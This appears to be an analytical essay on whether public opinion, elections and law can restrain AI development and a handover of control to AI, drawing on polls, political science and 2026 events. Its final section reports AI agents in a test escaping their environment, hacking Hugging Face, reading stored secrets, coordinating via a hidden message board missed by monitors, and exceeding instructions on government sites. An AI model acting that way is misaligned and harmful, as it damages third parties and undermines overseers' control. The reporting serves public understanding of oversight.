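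Since then the public has become less sympathetic. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* that support for legal rights has fallen to 31 percent and support for the ban has risen to 69 percent. The share who think AI should be treated with respect has fallen from about 75 percent in 2021 to 63 percent. The share who expect sentient machines to harm people has risen from 69 to more than 82 percent.

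Even the people who still sympathize with AI are not necessarily willing to let it replace humanity. In the 2026 survey, 85 percent wanted sentient AI to be subservient to humans and 63 percent wanted AI treated with respect. Those shares add up to 148 percent, so at least 48 percent wanted both. By the same reasoning, at least 32 percent wanted AI respected and also wanted a ban on creating sentient AI. Those two views are consistent, because if we would owe something to a sentient machine, that is a reason to be careful about making one.

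Jacy Reese Anthis, a researcher on the survey, expects a growing divide between people who want to "coevolve" with AI and people who flatly oppose it. He points to users who already have AI friends or romantic partners. Critch has a similar worry about romances with chatbots, but so far the averages have moved the other way.

### Opinion outside the United States

Nearly all of these figures are American. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* is consistent with them. China may be different. Jasmine Sun spent weeks interviewing people there and, according to Qureshi's summary, found pragmatic acceptance that technology is coming whatever anyone thinks, more than optimism about it.

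Interviews can't show how common this attitude is, and its presence towards everyday AI is weak evidence about replacement. If people felt the same way about replacement, they would be acquiescing to it, and a survey that measured only approval of AI rule would miss that. Results from the United States don't show what people would accept in a country where they feel they have less choice.

### What insiders say, and what others say about them

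The closest available figure for insider support for handover is one person's impression. Williams cites Teslo, who estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover and believes the view is even more common inside AI companies. The safety community consists of people who work on preventing AI disasters, many of them at universities and charities, so the percentage doesn't measure support among insiders specifically. Teslo mentions in her essay on handover that she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks earlier. Her account is useful evidence that people there express this view openly, but three weeks of conversation isn't enough to tell whether 35 percent of them hold it or 15 percent.

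Teslo has also overheard people say that humanity's disappearance would be acceptable if something better replaced it, but most of the people she describes want humanity to survive. Her handover estimate is therefore not a count of people who want humans gone.

Sun's evidence comes from longer conversations, of about an hour each, with individual researchers at frontier companies. She found a smaller group whose views she calls "successionist-lite", meaning that they don't care whether humans or AIs run things, or would prefer AIs to. One influential person told her that he was a lot more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. The label therefore covers some people who support handover and others who are closer to successionism.

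AI company leaders say publicly that they want humans in control. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that in November Sam Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and that Dario Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei was responding to a report by the news outlet Axios. Mowshowitz quotes the report as describing a widespread opinion at Anthropic that people should give up "some decision-making power" to machines far more capable than themselves.

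The dispute is partly about wording, as with the polls. Mowshowitz says AIs will obviously get some decision-making power, since a programming assistant makes decisions all day. Amodei objected that the report blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task such as driving a car. If a pollster asked Anthropic's staff whether AI should have "some decision-making power", nearly everyone might say yes, and we would learn almost nothing about whether they support handing control to AI.

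Public denials are also weak evidence of what insiders believe. A chief executive who favoured handover would have reason not to say so while most customers and voters oppose it. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" for commercial and political advantage. But the private impressions have the opposite bias, because people are more likely to repeat a startling remark from a party than a conventional one.

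### Petitions and surveys of researchers

The largest list of insider names is on *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signers include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

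This shows that concern about losing control reaches the top of these companies. It doesn't show what proportion of staff share it, because signatories chose themselves, and people who didn't sign may have disagreed, been cautious or not read the text. A signature also doesn't rule out support for handover. Someone who wants to entrust the future to AI eventually would have good reason to want time to test it first, and a successionist might sign for fear that a hurried project would produce an unworthy successor.

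Surveys of AI researchers have a different limitation, because most researchers have no access to frontier systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on an autumn survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The apparent similarity to public opinion may not mean much, because the Quinnipiac and CBS results show that a total for "slow or stop" can move by twenty points depending on the options offered.

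University College London (UCL) surveyed a much larger group, more than 4,000 AI researchers. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) reports the UCL team's conclusion that researchers are mostly not worried about AI as a threat to human existence. The survey also compared researchers with the British public on the narrower question of what data companies may use to train AI. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25 percent of AI industry workers would allow training on any publicly available data, against 20 percent of the public. Academics were closer to the public than to industry.

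A five-point difference is small, considering that the industry profits from free data. This doesn't show that the gap on replacement is equally small, but the comparison is useful because, unlike in nearly all the other evidence, both groups answered the same question.

No known representative survey has asked staff at frontier AI companies whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace or rule humanity. A survey of 300 randomly chosen employees, if all answered honestly, could easily show whether the share who accept replacement was closer to one in twenty or one in five hundred. It would find about 15 such people in the first case and would have a 55 percent chance of finding none in the second. A small set of interviews is much weaker evidence, because 25 interviews would miss a view held by one person in twenty about 28 percent of the time.

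Honest answers would be harder to get than a large sample. Guests at Faggella's symposium spoke freely on condition that nobody named them, and employees might suspect that their employer could trace their answers to an online survey. The risk from insiders also depends on how many would act on their beliefs, which even an excellent survey couldn't measure, because few people would admit to planning sabotage.

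### Predicting extinction and approving of it

We lack direct evidence of how many insiders accept replacement, and their estimates of the risk of extinction can't substitute for it. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco put the chance at 10 percent or more, including Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend). But someone can believe the risk is that high and keep working in AI without being content with extinction.

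How likely someone thinks an outcome is does not show whether they want it. A doctor who tells a patient that an operation has a 10 percent chance of killing them does not want the patient to die. Someone could also put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and still think it would be good.

Continuing to build the system shows, beyond the estimate, that the person considers the risk worth running, thinks others would run it more recklessly, or feels unable to stop it. These are all reasons for criticism, but the last is acquiescence and none is successionism. In her essay on the Blue Rose poll, Teslo describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," he said. He probably wouldn't say that if he thought the outcome was good.

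The doctor comparison fails in one respect, because a patient consents to the operation, while the public has not consented to a 10 percent risk of extinction and the polls suggest that it would refuse. But this objection is about who has the right to take the risk, and it applies equally to an engineer who would be heartbroken if humanity went extinct.

Surveys often mix up prediction and approval by asking how *concerned* people are. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all. Roser takes the combined 73 percent to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is reasonable, since it would be odd to worry about something impossible. Lack of concern is harder to interpret.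 Most of the 11 percent probably think that AI will never be that powerful, but a successionist who expected extinction within ten years could truthfully give the same answer.

The UCL finding has the same ambiguity. Researchers who are not worried about extinction most likely consider it far-fetched, but some of them may not mind it. To separate the two, a survey would need one question about how likely replacement is and another about whether it would be acceptable if it happened and the machines flourished. It would also need a question about whether respondents would try to prevent it, since many people who find it unacceptable might do nothing.

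### An argument about opposition

The counterargument is usually that public acceptance of replacement matters more than acceptance among insiders. This fits poorly with the public polls, which show that most Americans do not accept even AI rule and have become more hostile to AI in recent years. For now, public opinion can matter mainly by restraining what insiders do.

The polls do not show how much public opposition would slow AI development in practice. People give up nothing by saying they would push an imaginary button. When Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86 percent were in favour, but most people in that poll wanted slower development anyway, so a slowdown was hardly a sacrifice for them. A harder test would be to ask whether they would pay higher prices, give up a service they use every day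 or change their vote. The 59 percent who reject living under superintelligent AI could include many people who would complain but put up with it. Whether they act on their opinion depends on how much they care about AI compared with other issues, and on whether elections and laws give them a way to act.

The counterargument could instead be a forecast that acceptance will grow. Present hostility does not refute that, since five years is a short record and opinion could shift as people come to depend on AI. Sun thinks visible medical breakthroughs would make people more positive, and health and science are among the most popular uses of AI in Blue Rose's polling. But being grateful for a cancer drug is very different from consenting to AI rule, and anyone who forecasts growing acceptance needs to explain how one would lead to the other.

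## Whether public opinion shapes AI law and elections

Governments often do what most people want, at least on matters people care about. Researchers have established this fairly well for the United States, where most of the studies come from. They still disagree about whether officials are responding to the majority or to richer and better organised people who happen to want the same thing. The counterargument holds only if officials are responding at least partly to the majority. If they follow the public only when powerful groups agree with it, a shift in public opinion alone would change very little.

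### How often policy follows opinion

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) collected questions that American pollsters had asked more than once between 1935 and 1979. They found 357 cases in which opinion shifted by at least six percentage points, and checked how policy had changed by about a year later. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 153 cases, in the opposite direction in 78 and not at all in 120, while six cases were unclear. When policy changed, it moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time, and about 90 percent of the time for opinion shifts of 20 points or more.

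Some attitudes to AI have already changed enough to matter. For example, support for banning the creation of sentient machines rose by 11 points between 2021 and 2026 in the Sentience Institute's surveys.

Agreement between opinion and policy doesn't prove that one caused the other. A president can persuade voters to want what the White House already planned, and a war can change opinion and policy together. Page and Shapiro examined which changed first and concluded that opinion affects policy more than the reverse. They also warned against assuming that American government is this responsive in general.

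Burstein (2003) reviewed 30 such studies in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*. Opinion had some effect in about three-quarters of the tests and a substantial one in at least a third. The effect was stronger on issues that voters cared about more, and it mostly remained when researchers accounted for interest groups and political parties. These figures probably overstate the influence of opinion, because pollsters tend to ask about issues that people already care about and don't ask about most government decisions.

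### Whether average citizens have any influence of their own

The best-known challenge is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). Gilens and Page recorded whether the government adopted each of 1,779 policy changes within four years, using changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. They estimated support among people at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and tallied the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries.

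The views of average citizens predicted what the government did when considered alone. But when Gilens and Page put average citizens, the affluent and interest groups into one statistical model, the coefficient for average citizens dropped to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Average citizens still got much of what they wanted, but on this interpretation only because affluent people wanted the same things, so by the test used here average citizens were almost never decisive.

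Three replies used the same data. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulations to show that the model tends to greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens. The preferences of average and affluent citizens are so closely correlated (0.78) that small errors in measuring them can make one group's influence look like the other's. The model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in what the government adopted.

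Enns (2015) argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where the affluent like a type of policy more than middle-income people do, both groups usually rank policies in a similar order. A government that ignored the affluent and followed the preferences of middle-income people would therefore have done roughly what the actual government did.

These replies greatly weaken the claim that average citizens have no influence, but they don't prove that citizens have any. Average citizens could win 47 percent of disagreements through real influence or by luck. It is also unclear how much this dispute matters for AI. The replies focus on income, but the public's main rival on AI policy is an organised industry, and there is little evidence that affluent Americans in general want AI to rule them.

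Gilens and Page also found that when 80 percent of the public favoured a new policy, the American government adopted it only about 43 percent of the time. This resistance to change helps AI companies, which don't need a new law to build more capable AI, and hurts anyone who wants Congress to order a halt. The same resistance would help the public if a handover required legislation, such as a law allowing AI systems to hold public office, because opponents would only need to block it.

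### Why salience matters

Political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that expertise and access help companies most when few voters are paying attention. Culpepper compared fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters followed these fights, and managers of large companies usually got the rules they wanted, because politicians relied on their expertise and much of the work took place in informal committees. Executive pay, by contrast, received heavy newspaper coverage and angered voters, which gave politicians a reason to overrule the managers.

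By this standard AI is an odd issue, because most Americans have an opinion about it but very few rank it first. In September 2026 a group founded by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who favours AI regulation, commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half said AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The low ranking is more credible because Bores's group would presumably have preferred a different result.

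Similarly, in a poll after the November elections, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1 percent, among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). When Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

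The 1 percent figure probably understates AI's importance to voters, because some who named the cost of living as their main concern may have been thinking of electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Even so, both polls suggest that many voters would welcome a law on AI but few would punish a politician for failing to pass one. Industry lobbyists can succeed under those conditions, especially on technical details.

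### What AI money bought in November 2026

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters chose every member of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. They were the first elections in which AI companies and their backers spent heavily. Most of the spending went through *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

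Two networks dominated AI super PAC spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The $250 million figure often cited in coverage combines AI spending with cryptocurrency spending, which accounted for about $170 million.

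Elon Musk, an AI insider, gave over $400 million, about five times what all the AI super PACs spent, and was by far the largest donor of the election, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). He funded Republican Senate candidates in Ohio and Texas, and both lost.

The AI networks concentrated on the primaries, in which each party picks its candidates. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they spent $50.7 million on them, including $21.3 million on one contest in New York City. Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI, was running there for the Democratic nomination. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher.

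Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for the industry. The better-funded side lost, and the side that opposed Bores got a winner with views on AI similar to his. Whatever decided the contest, both leading candidates apparently saw no advantage in opposing AI safety.

After the primaries, the industry became cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The largest exception was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan reports that Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

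The content of the networks' advertisements may be better evidence of public opinion than their record is. Curi reports that their television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. People who spend tens of millions of dollars on AI policy but talk to voters about something else presumably think voters would dislike their message on AI. Avoiding the subject is also a way around public opinion. A super PAC can help a candidate win on immigration or taxes, then hope for a sympathetic hearing when a committee writes the details of an AI bill.

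### Why the results are hard to interpret

Groups that want to regulate the industry saw the results as a verdict on AI. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) takes its title from a comment by Brad Carson, who co-founded one of these groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carson is the former congressman who argued against replacement at Faggella's symposium. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts to fight regulation.

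But Democrats did well almost everywhere, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Stan mentions stronger evidence against the earthquake theory from Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If voters had been choosing candidates for their views on AI, Republicans backed by the pro-safety network should have done better than those backed by its rival. Both groups mostly lost, which suggests that the party label mattered more, at least in close contests.

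Win rates don't show how much money matters either, because super PACs choose their races. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC network that the AI groups used as a model, boasted of backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Donors also often send money to allies who are in trouble, so many expensive defeats don't show that the money was useless, let alone that it drove voters away.

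Advertising by candidates raises the same difficulty. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns ran advertisements about what the group calls tech accountability, at an estimated cost of $60 million. Of these campaigns, 125 were Democratic and 28 were Republican. Between 2020 and 2024, the group had found two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, but it describes its method openly enough for readers to judge the numbers.

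The method has two weaknesses. The search terms included "surveillance" and "online safety", so some of the advertisements had little to do with AI. Candidates in close races also run more advertisements about everything, which may help explain why 86 percent of the closest Senate races featured the message. Tech Oversight's best argument is that campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, which is decent evidence that strategists thought the message would work. To find out whether it worked, researchers would need to compare Democrats who used it with similar Democrats in similar districts who did not.

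Polls differed on which party voters trusted with AI. In mid-September, Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena survey. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. Voters evidently hadn't settled on either party to restrain AI, which makes it harder to treat a Democratic win as a mandate for restraint.

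The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, published *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026), which distinguishes between AI's part in the campaign, its part in voters' decisions, and its effect on policy debates. The distinction helps explain how Carson and Buchanan could both be right, since AI appeared widely in advertisements and on some local ballots, but almost nobody named it as their reason for choosing a candidate.

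A small number of voters can still decide a close race. Suppose 1 percent of the electorate votes on AI alone and would otherwise have split evenly between two candidates. If all of them choose the candidate more sceptical of AI, the margin shifts by one percentage point. That would change the result in only a few districts, but a politician who can't tell in advance whether theirs is one of them may prefer to be careful.

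Politicians can respond to the public before anybody votes. In *Dynamic Representation*, Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson (1995) found that American policy follows changes in the public mood partly because voters replace officials and partly because officials try to anticipate voters. Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania may have been trying to anticipate voters in 2026, when both governors became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the election results alone would not show that both had shifted. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser quoted by Mills, took the shift as a sign of public pressure but admitted that he had not seen the governors' private polling.

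### The data-centre votes

In the local ballot measures on data centres, voters decided a policy question themselves. The side opposed to development won 40 of 41 contests across 10 states. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centres and other developments.

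The data centre votes are far better evidence of public power than the candidate races. The ballot questions carried no party labels, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Republican and Democratic areas voted. But towns that were happy to have a data centre had no reason to hold a vote, so 40 out of 41 exaggerates how hostile the country is.

The votes could also affect the pace of AI development. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, promised a moratorium on building data centres in Texas until the state passes laws on their use of water and power. Curi cites an estimate that Texas will provide 41 percent of new American data-centre capacity in 2028. She writes that nearly two-thirds of that year's new capacity could face delays if Ohio, Georgia and Arizona, where Democrats also won, are included. But most of the centres due in 2027 are already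 under construction, and most political analysts don't expect Democrats to block building permanently.

### Anger about one thing and law about another

Hardly any of this was about AI replacing or ruling humanity. In Texas, the candidates talked about taxes. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the state's sales tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost $3.3 billion, and quotes an organiser who said rural voters saw the same politicians closing schools and giving billions to data centres. Elsewhere, people complained about electricity bills and water. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works.

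Some of the anger was broader. Mamo said the voters he heard felt that the world was spinning faster and was less and less in their control, and weren't mad about any one thing AI was doing. That feeling is more closely related to handing control to AI than a complaint about water is. But a voter who feels this way could be satisfied by job guarantees or a slower economy, and might never think about whether machines should govern.

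Anger over one issue can produce law on another. The clearest historical case is probably Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel *The Jungle*. Sinclair wanted readers to care about the workers in Chicago's meatpacking plants, but readers were disgusted by the meat instead. Within months Congress passed a law on meat inspection, while the workers got very little. President Theodore Roosevelt signed the meat law on the same day as a second law, on the purity and labelling of food and drugs, which reformers had been trying to pass for years.

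The food and drug reformers succeeded because they had a bill ready that politicians could present as an answer to the scandal. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) calls such moments windows, which open when a pressing problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood come together. The workers' cause had a problem but no proposal that would have reassured people worried about their food.

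The anger could affect AI policy in at least two ways. A law passed for one reason may restrict something else. For example, a moratorium meant to protect the water supply could also limit the computing power available for training AI. Voters may also elect someone because of electricity bills, and that person then votes on every other issue, including AI. Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who sponsored an early and comprehensive state bill on AI, and Matt Little of Minnesota both won or were on course to win seats in Congress, according to Curi. They can support a bill on dangerous AI systems even if their voters were thinking about the cost of power.

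The anger could also fade before people turn to the question of replacement. Texas could end the tax exemption and make data centres pay for their own electricity, which would answer most of the complaints without changing which AI models anybody trains. In *The Public as Thermostat*, Christopher Wlezien (1995) found that Americans' demand for more defence spending fell after the government increased that spending. If demand for AI regulation works the same way, a law on electricity bills and jobs could make a later law on loss of control harder to pass. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht warns that public interest in AI could die out unless it is tied to popular policies.

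### What majorities have got so far

Support for AI regulation predates the 2026 campaign. Schneier, in *As the US Midterms Approach*, cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. Yet federal policy remained permissive, and President Donald Trump's administration campaigned against state regulation. In September 2026, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, but CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* describes Congress as making no progress. At the end of October, Mousicos noted that Congress had still not passed any federal AI law.

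This is evidence against the premise, although 17 months is short compared with the four years Gilens and Page allowed before they counted a proposal as a failure. But even if public opinion reliably changed the law, that would be a poor defence of its importance if the change took longer than developing the systems it was supposed to restrain.

The public's side has had more success at stopping the federal government from overruling the states. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties had lobbied against it, so voters were not solely responsible. But Democratic groups later attacked Republican incumbents for voting for it, and Curi reports that Democrats using AI as an issue defeated incumbents in Ohio,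 Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. In races like these, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the general swing to Democrats, but other members of Congress may not make that distinction.

California, New York and Illinois have also passed their own laws on frontier AI, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he campaigned on his defiance of his own party's president and won a state Senate race.

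The main proposals in Congress would impose new duties on companies and limit state AI laws. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden those laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, two of the same sponsors backed the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports from the largest developers, and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

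Such a bargain could give voters who favour safety standards the audits they want and give companies the single set of rules they want. Whether it was good for the public would depend on clauses that few voters will ever read, such as who may audit a model and what the government must prove before blocking one.

Culpepper's account suggests that companies will do best on clauses like these. Nick Penniman, a critic of the industry who founded the political reform group Issue One, doubts that some AI leaders want much regulation. Mills quotes him characterizing their message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really."

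A company could still act on that message without publicly opposing any bill. For example, it could endorse mandatory audits, then persuade a committee to let the government block a model only after proving in court that a catastrophe was imminent. Voters would see Congress pass a safety law, and probably only a few specialists would notice how hard it was to use.

### After the election

The people elected in November have not yet had a chance to pass any laws. Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. In Texas, Hinojosa wants new rules for data centres in the legislative session that ends in mid-2027.

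Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. Stock prices are a useful complement to polls because investors lose money when they are wrong, and a fall that large suggests that many of them expected the results to hurt the industry. But they may have been thinking mainly of delayed data centres and higher costs, and the fall may also have had other causes.

Leicht predicted a brief opening for policy after the midterms, followed by political chaos once the 2028 presidential primaries begin. *The Coming AI Backlash*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that political pressure builds the longer Washington puts off serious policymaking. These forecasts are compatible, and together they pose a problem for the counterargument. Pressure might keep rising through a year in which Congress is too busy campaigning to respond, and voters cannot replace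 that Congress until November 2028.

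## Whether the public decides if a dangerous system can be halted

Voters cannot replace the new Congress until 2028, but a halt does not always require a new law. In 2026, two AI companies suspended some of their own training and a state agency ordered driverless cars off the freeway, all without a legislative vote. During the same months, a president refused a slowdown that most Americans wanted. Public opinion seems to have mattered at some points in these decisions and very little at others.

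### The steps of a halt

A halt succeeds only if someone notices the danger, someone has the legal authority to act and is willing to use it, the companies and rival states involved comply, and the halt stays in place despite the losses it causes.

| Step | Who can take it | How public opinion enters |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger | Mainly staff, if it arises in training or testing; anyone, if it arises in public | Hardly at all, except through pressure for disclosure rules |
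| Having legal authority | The company itself, or officials whom a law empowers | Through elections and laws, usually years earlier |
| Being willing to act | Whoever holds the authority | Directly, if that person fears voters or customers |
| Complying | Developers and foreign governments | Weakly at home, and very little abroad |
| Outlasting the costs | Everyone who bears them | Directly, for as long as the halt lasts |

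The chance that a halt succeeds is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose that noticing the danger in time, having authority and getting compliance each have a 50 percent chance, and that a halt in force has an 80 percent chance of lasting. If officials have a 20 percent chance of being willing to act, the halt has a 2 percent chance of success. If public pressure made them certain to act, that chance would rise only to 10 percent.

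These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Public pressure on officials has the most effect when everything else is already in place. The public can also influence more than one step, for example by winning a law that gives an agency authority before anyone needs it. It has the least influence over whether anyone notices the danger, and if nobody does, strong opposition to dangerous systems makes no difference.

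### OpenAI stops part of its own work

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The models were working as *agents*, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents treated Hugging Face as a source of material that would help them complete the test.

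OpenAI's staff could have noticed the problem much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in May an internal team saw agents going online without permission and leaving each other notes on an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the same board, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own models were responsible.

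So insiders had the evidence and misjudged it, and an outsider could raise the alarm only because the agents attacked somebody else. The agents also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, which no outsider could have reported. Even after the disclosure, people outside the company depended on it for information. OpenAI commissioned a review from two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and June. State officials can demand information by subpoena, as Alabama's attorney general did in August, but only after an incident has happened.

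OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to pause training. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer. It cited the break-in and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's internal safety policy committed it to pausing development at that level of ability, as Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The government had no formal role in the decision. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

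Insiders decided this pause by the test used here, because no law would have stopped OpenAI's leaders from carrying on. Public opinion may have influenced them, since the company was reportedly preparing to sell shares and a reputation for recklessness would have cost it money. But they also had their own policy to follow and the employees' *Pacing the Frontier* statement to answer, and outsiders can't tell how much each of these pressures mattered.

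A company can also abandon such a policy. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, saying that pausing on its own might make the world less safe. It still paused some training for several weeks that summer after incidents involving its own models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The company's written policy was therefore a poor guide to what it would do, though in this case the difference was reassuring. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", with less left to companies' ad hoc decisions.

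These pauses were also less disruptive than a serious halt might be. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing it covers, and admitted to costly research delays. But work on its customer products continued, and it released Astra within weeks. In late September it paused training again, after finding that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. Customers who barely notice interruptions like these would notice if a company had to withdraw the model they were using.

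### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

On 12 September, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation had alarmed the public, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

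Amodei proposed three measures for pacing AI progress, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee, which Anthropic immediately committed to. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones and verify that everyone complied.

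The evaluators could have seen the message board in May, so they help with noticing a dangerous system. The agreement between companies is limited by their lack of authority. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Even company leaders who sincerely wanted to slow down together would therefore have needed help from the US government.

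President Trump refused to give it. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, in remarks that Hendrix quotes. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already argued that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. By this reasoning, an official's willingness to halt depends on whether they expect China to comply. If China carried on, the United States would lose its lead by halting, and the danger would remain.

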